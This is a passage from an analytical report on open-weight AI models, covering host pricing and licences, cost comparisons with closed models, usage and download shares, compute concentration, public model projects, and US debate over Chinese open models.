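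Newcomers can also come to rely on one source. Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that 69% of new Hugging Face models adapted from well-known open ones in February 2026 used Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba cannot take back the versions they built on, but it decides whether to publish the next one.

Once weights are public, several companies can host the same model and compete for customers. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to hosting companies. In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *Z.ai* listed 18 hosts for GLM-5.2, with output prices from $1 to $8 per million tokens. The most common prices were $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. The $1 host produced only 6 tokens a second, while one charging $6.60 produced 412, so hosts also compete on speed. About 16% of the tokens went through hosts charging $4.40 for output. Most of the rest went to hosts that charged less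 for input, output or both, although OpenRouter's software often picks the host for the customer. Mistral, a French company that develops its own models, was also selling access to GLM-5.2 in Europe, according to an earlier OpenRouter listing.

A restrictive licence can weaken this kind of competition. Under the Kimi K3 licence, which Willison quotes, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. The blog Interconnected points out that almost every cloud platform exceeds that threshold, and expects Moonshot to take a share of the hosts' revenue. A fee on every token would set a minimum for all the hosts' prices. When the weights came out in July, most of the seven hosts charged the same as Moonshot, $3 for input and $15 for output. Output prices later ranged from $9.60 to $18, according to OpenRouter's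 *MoonshotAI*, so the licence did not end price competition.

Open weights also make it easier to leave a supplier. A company that has fine-tuned an open model can move that version to another host or onto its own machines. Customers who leave a closed supplier have to start again with a different model and retest everything they have built.

Running an open model is still hard work. Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed developers in May 2026. Among those adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% of open-model users had one in production, compared with 63% of closed-model users. Large companies were much more likely than small ones to have closed models in production (73% against 54%), but company size made little difference for open models. In Mozilla's results, developers complained most often about the cost of infrastructure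 (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said that open models did not perform well enough, which probably understates the problem because people who had rejected open models from the start would not have answered the question.

### What 100 million tokens cost

Suppose a company's software reads 400 million tokens of input and produces 100 million tokens of output a month. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists lower prices for the current version, $8 and $40. The table compares both sets of prices with the most common price for GLM-5.2.

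| Monthly cost | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million output tokens | $440 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| 400 million input tokens | $560 | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| Total | $1,000 | $9,000 | $7,200 |

For output alone, Fable 5 costs about eleven times as much as GLM-5.2, and Fable 5.2 about nine times as much. Real bills are often lower because suppliers give large discounts on text that a model has recently processed, such as a long document sent again with each question. Fable 5.2's price for repeated text is $0.20 per million tokens, below the $0.26 that many GLM-5.2 hosts charge. If three-quarters of the input were repeated, the bills would be about $660 for GLM-5.2 and $4,860 for Fable 5.2. Customers who can wait save more. The host Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists GLM-5.2's successor at the same $1.40 and $4.40, and at half that for answers within 24 hours.

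The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta's Muse Spark used 59 million tokens on a set of tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 used 158 million. If GLM-5.2 used more tokens than Fable 5 by the same ratio, its output would cost about $1,180 a month, still less than a quarter of Fable 5's $5,000.

A model's mistakes can cost far more than its tokens. If the company's 100 million output tokens cover 1,000 tasks, and each failure costs $50 of an employee's time, the $4,560 saved on output disappears once GLM-5.2 fails 92 more tasks than Fable 5. The number of extra failures depends on the work. According to OpenRouter, GLM-5.2 solved 77.9% of the tasks on one version of a test of command-line agents, but only 1% on a later version. Someone rebuilding a large program would notice the difference between the two models, but someone sorting customer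 emails might not.

Better open models come closer to Fable 5 in quality but cost more than other open models. Mozilla found one that scored only two points below Fable 5 on a general index, at 30% of the price. On professional knowledge work, though, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. A company can also divide its work between models. If it used GLM-5.2 for 80% of its output and Fable 5 for the hardest 20%, it would pay $1,352 for output.

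Running the model on its own server would probably cost this company more than either service. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, so it needs roughly 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter. If a suitable server cost $12,000 a month (an invented figure), the company's workload would have to grow about twelvefold before self-hosting was as cheap as the hosts, which charge $1,000 for the present workload, even before staff costs. Hosts can charge so little because they share each server among many customers. Self-hosting makes more sense for very heavy users, and for organisations like the hospital that will pay extra for privacy.

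Dubach argues in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that companies that never host an open model can still benefit if the option to do so limits what closed suppliers charge. The limit is loose, since Anthropic's Fable 5.2 still costs nine times as much as GLM-5.2. Anthropic cut its prices by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but it also competes with OpenAI and Google, so the cut is weak evidence that open models hold prices down.

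### How much people use open models

No one can measure the total use of open models, because people can run copies on private servers without reporting it. The most detailed public record is OpenRouter's traffic, which Nagle and Yue (2025) used in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* to compare models on price, quality and usage. Closed models accounted for 80% of tokens on average and more than 95% of revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open models and scored only around 10% better on major tests.

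Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers paid for a closed model when a cheaper open model had better scores. Switching would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. They scaled this up to the whole market for access to language models, which one survey put at $35.1 billion, and reached a preferred estimate of $24.8 billion in forgone savings. Other methods gave estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

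The estimate is useful mainly as a measure of how much customers value things other than price and test scores. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so the rest may behave differently, and many large customers negotiate unlisted prices. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they could not observe every quality buyers care about. A bank that pays extra for a reliable supplier, a familiar contract or a model from its own country has not necessarily wasted the money. But the estimate also leaves out the value of open models to people who fine-tune them or learn from them.

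Usage on OpenRouter has since shifted heavily toward open models. The investor Tunguz put their share of tokens at 69.1% in June 2026. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices and switch, so the shift is probably smaller in the wider market.

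A large share of tokens also brings in much less revenue when the tokens are cheap. If closed models still cost six times as much, a 69.1% share of tokens would give open models only about 27% of revenue. Their share of revenue across the whole AI industry was just 4%, according to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report*. Open models can therefore save customers a lot of money without earning their developers much.

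Downloads on Hugging Face are spread unevenly across models. Hugging Face (2026) found that 200 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads, while about half of all models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times. theCUBE Research reports that by August, 1.5% of the site's repositories had 99.2% of the downloads. The second figure is less extreme than it sounds, because 1.5% of nearly three million repositories is still about 44,000.

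Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand explain that automated tests can download a small model repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. About three-quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Concentration would worry competition authorities less if leaders were easy to replace, and leading open models have been. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January. By then, a model Xiaomi had released in December had 27.2%. Meta's Llama led with 37.4% in January 2025 but had fallen to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so some people were surely still using Llama.

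### Why companies give models away

Companies that publish weights usually hope to make money from something else. Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, sells the chips that run them, so every popular open model can add to demand for its main product. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Interconnected describes how the company has offered the most advanced version of Qwen only on its own cloud, where customers may stay and buy other services.

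Giving a model away can also hurt a rival that depends on selling one. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Patience argues that publishing a 30-billion-parameter model costs it almost no revenue, because it would not have sold much access to a model of that size anyway. Companies that do sell access then face a free alternative. Meta does give up the ability to see how people use the model when they run it on their own machines.

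Smaller companies need the attention that open weights can bring. According to Interconnected, Moonshot decided to publish its later Kimi models because the first, which was closed, attracted so little interest. Developers in the United States gradually adopted the later models for coding, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times. Moonshot was also so short of computing capacity that it paused new sign-ups. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an analyst, Chan, who says that publishing weights lets such a company use hardware that other businesses have already paid for. But those businesses also collect the customers' money, which explains Moonshot's new licence.

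In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure these incentives with a statistical model of developers' choices on Hugging Face. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must expect most of the reward later. The method assumes that companies choose sensibly, so it can't distinguish a company that published its weights by mistake from one with a long-term plan. Still, the result fits what companies have done, and it suggests that they may stop publishing weights when the later reward no longer seems likely.

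### Meta's changes of course

Meta quickly changed its mind about open weights. After the first LLaMA leaked in 2023, it released later versions for download, and by early 2025 Llama had more downloads than any other open model family. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that this gave Meta influence over the wider industry even as its rivals earned more by selling access. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a failure. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, according to Fortune (2026).

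Meta's Superintelligence Lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but withheld the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg said that open models would follow. In early August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, also closed. Five days later it promised to publish that model's weights and released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

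Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta had promised the larger model's weights within a few weeks. Meta released them after nine weeks, on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The licence is therefore less permissive than Muse Glimmer's.

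When Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark closed, people who had downloaded Llama could still use it, but they lost the prospect of a better version. That is a serious loss for a business built on Llama, because models go out of date within months. Other open models were available by then, so users could switch. A company choosing an open model should consider how many developers publish comparable ones, because a single developer's promise to stay open offers little assurance.

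### Antitrust and the safety argument

In July 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote in *On Open-Weights Foundation Models* that such models could encourage innovation, lower costs and give consumers more choice, as open-source software had done. A year earlier, FTC staff had warned of companies that are "open first, closed later", which use openness to attract customers and data, then close their systems once people depend on them. Meta's course resembles the first half of this pattern, but it had hardly locked anyone in, since Llama's users had already begun leaving for other models.

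Many supporters of open weights accuse closed developers of using safety to protect themselves from competition. A company that sells access gains if the law makes free alternatives illegal or expensive. Some rules would do this without mentioning openness, such as a requirement that every developer monitor its users, which nobody who published weights could meet. Expensive tests also favour large companies, because a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for a $5 million evaluation, while a university might not be able to. Ars Technica notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation by rivals. Such help would protect their sales whether or not it improved safety.

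Closed developers can reply that a company may profit from a warning that is also true. The warnings about hacking rest partly on tests by AISI and CAISI, which sell no models. The mandatory testing that Anthropic wants would also cover its own models, and the company has given up sales by reserving Mythos for vetted users. The critics have commercial interests too, since Meta, Nvidia and the hosting companies all gain when models are free.

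Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to judge a proposed rule by its effects. A rule that applies the same tests to open and closed models of equal ability, and exempts small models, is unlikely to be a disguised attack on competitors. A ban on publishing any weights above a certain size would deserve much more suspicion, because size is a poor guide to danger and closed models of the same size would stay on sale. Even a fair rule may restrict open weights more, since developers who publish weights cannot rely on filters on their own servers to pass the tests. That would reduce competition, but it may be justified for models that add serious risk.

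### Whether free models starve investment

If anyone can sell a model at roughly the cost of running it, the developer may never recover what it spent on training. Closed developers face a similar problem when an open model catches up. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $1 billion on a model and earns $250 million a month from it, after running costs, until an equally good open model appears. If its earnings then fell to zero, it would break even with a lead of four months and lose $500 million with a lead of two. A shorter lead is good for customers today but could leave nobody willing to fund the next model.

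Earnings don't fall to zero, however. Nagle and Yue found that customers kept paying for closed models even when cheaper open ones scored better. Investment has continued too. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion in spending on AI infrastructure for 2025, and Fortune reports that Meta has committed hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because much of the money buys capacity to run models, and investors might have spent even more without open competitors. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that open weights have already left frontier development short of money.

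The developers of open models seem to be under more pressure. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August, which Mozilla describes as the first such rise for an open model. Moonshot now wants a share of the hosts' revenue, and Meta attached commercial terms to its best open model. Companies with large profits from advertising, chips or cloud services can keep giving models away for as long as it suits them, while a company like Moonshot has to earn or raise the money. DeepSeek's customers can take its published weights to a cheaper host, which limits the effect of a price rise on an existing open model. They have no such protection if a developer closes its next model.

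## Control of data, chips and cloud computing

When a developer stops publishing weights, few of the businesses that built on them can afford to train a replacement, because a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, an enormous collection of text and engineers who know how to use both. Some critics conclude that open weights do little to change who holds power.

### The argument that open models change little

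The best-known version of this argument is in *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023), and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2024. *Open (For Business)* examines which of the resources behind an AI system can be opened to anyone. A developer can publish weights, code and documents cheaply, but building a large model from scratch, or serving one to millions of people, also requires data centres, so only organisations that can pay for the equipment can do either.

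Widder and colleagues accepted that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, and make some auditing possible. But they argued that openness alone creates neither democratic access to AI nor meaningful competition. They also thought some large companies used openness to strengthen their position, since publishing a model can bring a company unpaid work, an argument against regulation and the chance to set standards that others follow.

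NTIA judged in 2024 that open weights were unlikely to change the market for advanced models much, because so few organisations had the computing power to build them. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, was more worried about closed models, which it said could extend the power that a few technology companies already had. Both could be right, since open weights might not break up a concentrated market but might still keep it from becoming more concentrated.

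### Who owns the computing power, and who uses it

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated since Widder and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate misses some owners and compares chips by their maximum speed, which is only a rough guide to how useful they are. Epoch AI also reports that even OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these companies for computing power.

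But the owners of computing power rent out much of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together had probably under half. Smaller companies can rent some of the rest. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee AI, an American start-up, built an open model with 400 billion parameters for about $20 million. A company can therefore train a large model without being one of the giants, though few universities could spend that much on one.

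By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. The five American owners therefore don't dominate the making of open models either. Some of the Chinese companies are also very large, and Alibaba has its own cloud. Hosting is more spread out. For example, 18 companies sell access to GLM-5.2, though some hosts may rent their machines from the largest owners.

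### What openness would mean at each layer

A fully open chip would have a published design that any suitable factory could make. This is a distant prospect because very few factories can make advanced chips. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* points out that Nvidia dominates the hardware used for open models, even though Chinese models now lead in downloads. Epoch AI found that Google has more AI computing power than any other company, mainly because it designs its own chips. So Nvidia has competition, but designing a chip makes sense only for a very large buyer. Small buyers also have little bargaining power with Nvidia, which gets about half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers, according to Epoch AI.

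Software adds to Nvidia's control over AI chips. Programs use its chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and code written for CUDA needs changes before it runs on another company's chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the training of Apertus, the Swiss public model. One of the model's mathematical functions stopped the training program from compiling, so engineers at the national supercomputing centre wrote a new version in CUDA and then made it about 20% faster. This made one more part of a fully published model dependent on Nvidia. Developers could reduce this dependence by using tools that support several makers' chips, and public computing centres could insist on such tools when they buy equipment.

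In cloud computing, openness would have to mean fair terms of access. Anyone could rent chips at published prices and leave without a penalty, and cloud providers could not give their own models priority when chips were scarce. At present, providers largely decide whom to serve and on what terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, so some of their cloud customers are their competitors. Ensuring fair access would take new laws or many more independent and public data centres.

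Training data are easier to share, but they have many owners. Developers can collect much of the public web, but publishers hold archives, laboratories hold experimental records and popular AI services hold their users' conversations. Collecting public data can also cause trouble for a newcomer. During the Apertus project, somebody at the Swiss centre sent automated requests to a huge number of websites, partly to check which ones had opted out of data collection. The traffic looked like an attack and set off alarms at internet providers. If they had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists in other fields would have lost access to services they needed. A shared public dataset with clear permissions would save each new developer from repeating this work, though someone would have to negotiate and pay for the licences.

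Training code is already fairly open. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source and the Future of AI* (2026) lists free tools that many companies rely on, such as PyTorch for research and Kubernetes for managing large groups of machines. The Apertus team adapted Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free training program. This fits Widder and colleagues' point about setting standards, because free software designed for Nvidia's chips helps sell them. Developers are much more secretive about what they tried and abandoned. Ai2 estimates that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work. If developers published those experiments, others could avoid repeating their mistakes.

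Published weights already let people adapt AI models on a large scale. According to Constellation Research, by July 2026 others had published 151,448 models based on Alibaba's Qwen and were adding roughly 180 to 210 a day. Far fewer organisations build models from scratch. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of significant models developed in 2025: 59 in the United States, 35 in China, and one each in France and Britain. Everyone else mostly adapts what these developers choose to publish, and that will continue until more groups can pay for training.

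Most people use AI through applications. Open applications would let users take their history to another provider, and let companies replace the model inside a product without rebuilding the rest. Some free software helps with this, including the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to data. But Business Standard (2026) reports that open models still struggle because of the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and tasks. Mozilla adds that closed suppliers include security certification and health privacy terms by default. Marketplaces can also change owners. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends a lot of traffic to open models.

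### Three attempts to publish more than weights

Olmo 3 is one of the most complete releases. Wolfe notes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that people could retrain the models from scratch with what Ai2 published. Training the larger reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour (*Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*). That figure covers only the final training. If exploratory work made up 82% of the whole effort, the total would be $2.75 million ÷ 0.18, or about $15 million, before salaries. NVIDIA and the US National Science Foundation support Ai2's work on open models.

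Apertus came out in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Coles and colleagues report that training the larger version took about three months and over 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). At the same rate of $2 per GPU hour, that would cost at least $12 million, though the centre used its own machine. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the public contribution to this and related models was over 10 million GPU hours, plus money from the board that oversees the two universities.

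The US Department of Energy is planning a more limited release. Its Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In August 2026 it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for researchers (US Department of Energy, 2026). According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), national laboratories supply reviewed material for the first model, such as experimental data and simulation records, and judge the results. Arcee finds the computing power, prepares the data and trains the model.

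| | Olmo 3 | Apertus | Genesis-Science-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, or planned for release | Weights, checkpoints, data, code and logs | Weights, checkpoints, data and code | Weights, a technical report, and some training exercises and demonstrations |
| Size of the largest model | 32 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Not given at launch |
| Computing for its training | About 1.4 million GPU hours | Over 6 million GPU hours | Arcee is to secure it |
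| Cost at $2 per GPU hour | About $2.75 million | At least $12 million | Not given at launch; Arcee's earlier 400-billion-parameter model cost about $20 million |

The planned Genesis release does not list the training data, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the training. The US Department of Energy asks for models with "transparent provenance", but its own laboratories do not need the data to be published. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* says the laboratories may need to run a model on their own machines, keep one version for years and avoid permanent dependence on an outside service. They can do all of this with the weights and without the training data.

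Public spending on models may also take money from other research. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI science projects under the wider Genesis Mission (Clare Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). A year into the mission, its director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that the department was diverting research funds to the mission (Clare Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

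### Why Landay thinks science needs full publication

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argued in August 2026 that the debate over Chinese open-weight models had missed a larger problem. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he calls publishing weights alone "open distribution", because people can run the model but can't see what its developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. The institute wants releases to reach the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires code, tools and either the training data or a description of it detailed enough to audit.

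Landay argues that without these, researchers can't study how training data shape a model's cultural assumptions, audit how fairly it represents different populations, or test new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears. Olmo supports the points about data. Ai2 says independent researchers have used its releases to find gaps in a model's medical knowledge and to study how it reuses human-written text. But testing designs at scale takes computing power, which publication doesn't provide.

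Landay also points out that major advances, including the transformer (the design behind most language models), came from published research that others could question and improve. This is good evidence for publishing methods but weaker evidence for publishing whole datasets, since other laboratories could build transformers from a description.

Landay wants universities to build leading systems themselves, because they can plan beyond the next product and study questions that will never earn money. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a large model, but its developers say they are not trying to compete with private frontier models. Ai2's Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, is a cheaper option for research. It consists of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training. A researcher can start from a checkpoint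 and try a different training method. A small group could afford this, but it could not study anything that appears only in much larger models.

### When a community keeps its recordings

Some people have good reasons to oppose full publication of their data. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, the country's Indigenous language, even though the language has almost no commercial market. The broadcaster is doing this under a licence written to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them.

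A speech model typically learns from recordings matched with written transcripts. If the broadcaster published its collection for anyone to use, a company with far more computing power could train a better model on it and sell the result back to Māori speakers, who would have no say in its price or uses. The recordings may be the only layer of the AI stack that these communities control. Giving them away while a few companies keep the chips and data centres would worsen the imbalance that Widder and colleagues described. Publishing only the speech model's weights would protect the recordings better, but others could still use the model to transcribe new recordings and train a competing model on the transcripts.

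This kind of control has drawbacks. A linguist may be refused access for poor reasons, outsiders can't easily check whether the data cover every dialect, and someone has to decide who speaks for the community. A model might meet the Open Source AI Definition with a description in place of the recordings, but not with a licence that limits who may use it. Landay's standard also allows an auditable account in place of the data.

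The communities' position has a parallel in the Genesis programme, which, according to the US Department of Energy, lets each contributor specify how others may handle its material. If a physics laboratory can set such terms, it is hard to see why a language community should have to accept worse ones. Researchers could still work with the recordings under an agreement with the communities.

### Public computing, access rules and weights

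Public computing helps far more groups when they have published weights to start from. Suppose a government has 10 million GPU hours to give away, about what the Swiss centre committed. One team could train a model like the larger Apertus with 6 million and use the rest for experiments. If the government instead divided the hours equally among 100 universities, each would get 100,000, a sixtieth of what that model needed. None could train such a model, but each could adapt an existing one if its weights were published. If one round of fine-tuning took 2,000 GPU hours (an invented figure), each university could run 50 rounds.

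Public computing does more than open weights can to help train new models, but the amounts are still small. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, has 10,752 Nvidia chips of the type used for Apertus, while Meta expected to have more than 30 times as many chips of the same generation by the end of 2024. Alps also runs weather and climate models, so more hours for language models can mean fewer for other work. Public ownership also lets officials decide whose project gets time.

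Rules on access would cost the public less. A law could require large cloud companies to serve competitors on the same terms as their own teams. Such a law would help a start-up that has money but can't get chips. It would not increase the supply of chips during a shortage or make them affordable for a university, so it would probably spread power among companies more than to organizations outside industry.

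Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers of frontier open-weight models, paid only when a model meets set standards for performance and safety. The promise could help these developers raise money, which some of them say is difficult. But they would probably spend much of it renting chips from the companies that already own most of them. More developers could then build models without any change in who owns the chips.

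Widder and colleagues are persuasive about what it takes to build a frontier model, but using a good model takes much less. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents in-house, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs it locally to prepare political news (CSCS, 2026). Neither has to send its text to a commercial AI provider. Hugging Face adds that governments can adapt open-weight models to local data and run them on domestic hardware, which reduces their reliance on foreign clouds. Governments will still have to replace that hardware eventually, probably with chips from one of the same few suppliers.

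## National security and reliance on Chinese open models

A government that runs an open model on its own machines usually depends on foreign suppliers for both the model and the chips. Hedlin wrote in September 2026 that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, naming GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. When companies in one country supply so much of the world's downloadable AI, their decisions about publishing weights become an issue in relations between governments.

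In 2024, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that rival states could use American open models for military and intelligence work and learn from their design, which would weaken US controls on chip exports. Leading laboratories had already built models similar to Llama 2 by following its architecture and training process. In 2026, the US government was discussing how to keep American companies from using Chinese models.

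### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese laboratories scrambled to respond and how open-weight models soon became central to their efforts.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its quality surprised people abroad. R1 also changed minds at the Chinese company now called Z.ai, which had kept its best model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, who said R1 showed the company's leaders that giving a model away could make them famous and still bring in business. Li also thought that a Chinese company had to publish weights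 to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API".

Lambert and Brand counted Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models, grouped by the country where each developer has its headquarters. Downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025.

| Total downloads since November 2023 | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
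| Chinese models | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| American models | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| European models | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

The Chinese lead in downloads comes from one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. All the other Chinese families together had about 208 million, far fewer than the American ones. Much of Qwen's total comes from small models, whose downloads overstate their use. But usage on OpenRouter also shifted toward Chinese models, with DeepSeek and Xiaomi ahead of Qwen. Among the most used open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

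Good American open models could still attract users. For their size, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had exceptionally many downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had fewer than Lambert and Brand's benchmark. This suggests that many developers chose Chinese models because few American companies offered comparable ones.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for web interface programming, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. Moonshot itself put the model behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 overall, so the result showed a narrower gap rather than a Chinese lead.

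### Four separate concerns

American critics of Chinese open models often present several dangers as one, but these dangers have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A foreign model may contain hidden faults or censorship. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads as other countries adopt them. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 support part of this, though CrowdStrike did not think the insecure code the model wrote was deliberate. A closed Chinese service could have the same faults, would be harder to test and would also receive its users' text. The Open Source Initiative warns in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that restrictions would make Chinese models opaque to Americans while everyone else kept using them. That would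 be true of a ban on all downloads, but a rule for businesses could exempt researchers.

The United States could also lose influence over technical standards. Cheung and Wang cite Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt free Chinese models to accept the standards and rules that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". At a CNAS event, a speaker named Weinstein warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). Lawfare compares open weights with the telephone network that Ethiopia bought from a Chinese supplier and took a decade to pay off. Ethiopia regained some bargaining power only by splitting a later contract between two Chinese companies.

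The comparison with Ethiopia is weaker for model weights than for the products sold with them. Replacing a telephone network means digging up equipment, while developers left Llama for other models within months. A country that also buys Chinese chips, cloud contracts and training would find it much harder to switch. Free weights can lead to those sales, but a cheap closed service can too.

The risk that people will download a model and misuse it depends on its weights being open, but the developer's nationality hardly matters. A criminal can also remove the refusals from an open American model, and won't obey a rule about which models American businesses may use.

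The remaining concern, and the one that most worries Dario Amodei of Anthropic, is that a rival state could have stronger AI than the United States. A state could build such a model in secret. Cheung and Wang do identify some ways publication helps China: developers around the world improve the models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. But Moonshot could give its files to a chipmaker privately, and Americans can use the public improvements too.

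| Concern | If the Chinese model were closed | If US businesses could not use Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden faults or censorship | The faults would remain and be harder to examine | Businesses that obeyed would avoid them |
| Loss of influence over standards | The model might spread more slowly | Other countries could go on adopting it |
| Misuse by anyone | The developer could block users and add filters | Criminals and foreign users would be unaffected |
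| A rival state with stronger AI | The state could still use it | The state could still use it |

A ban on business use would therefore help most against hidden faults, which the government could also address by testing models or requiring companies to test them before use. It would help least against the two dangers that most alarm people who worry about catastrophe.

### The dispute of July 2026

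The idea of a ban had come up before. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, says that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, adds from the same report that the White House had considered letting companies use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for data leaks. It says the Commerce Department had also circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains, until officials worried about harming innovation stopped them.

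Axios reported on 20 July, four days after Kimi K3's release, on renewed efforts inside the administration to ban Chinese AI models, helped by the departure of officials who favoured open competition. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, pointed out that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anybody can download the files. Officials were also considering purchasing rules and security warnings, which might deter companies from using the models without forbidding it.

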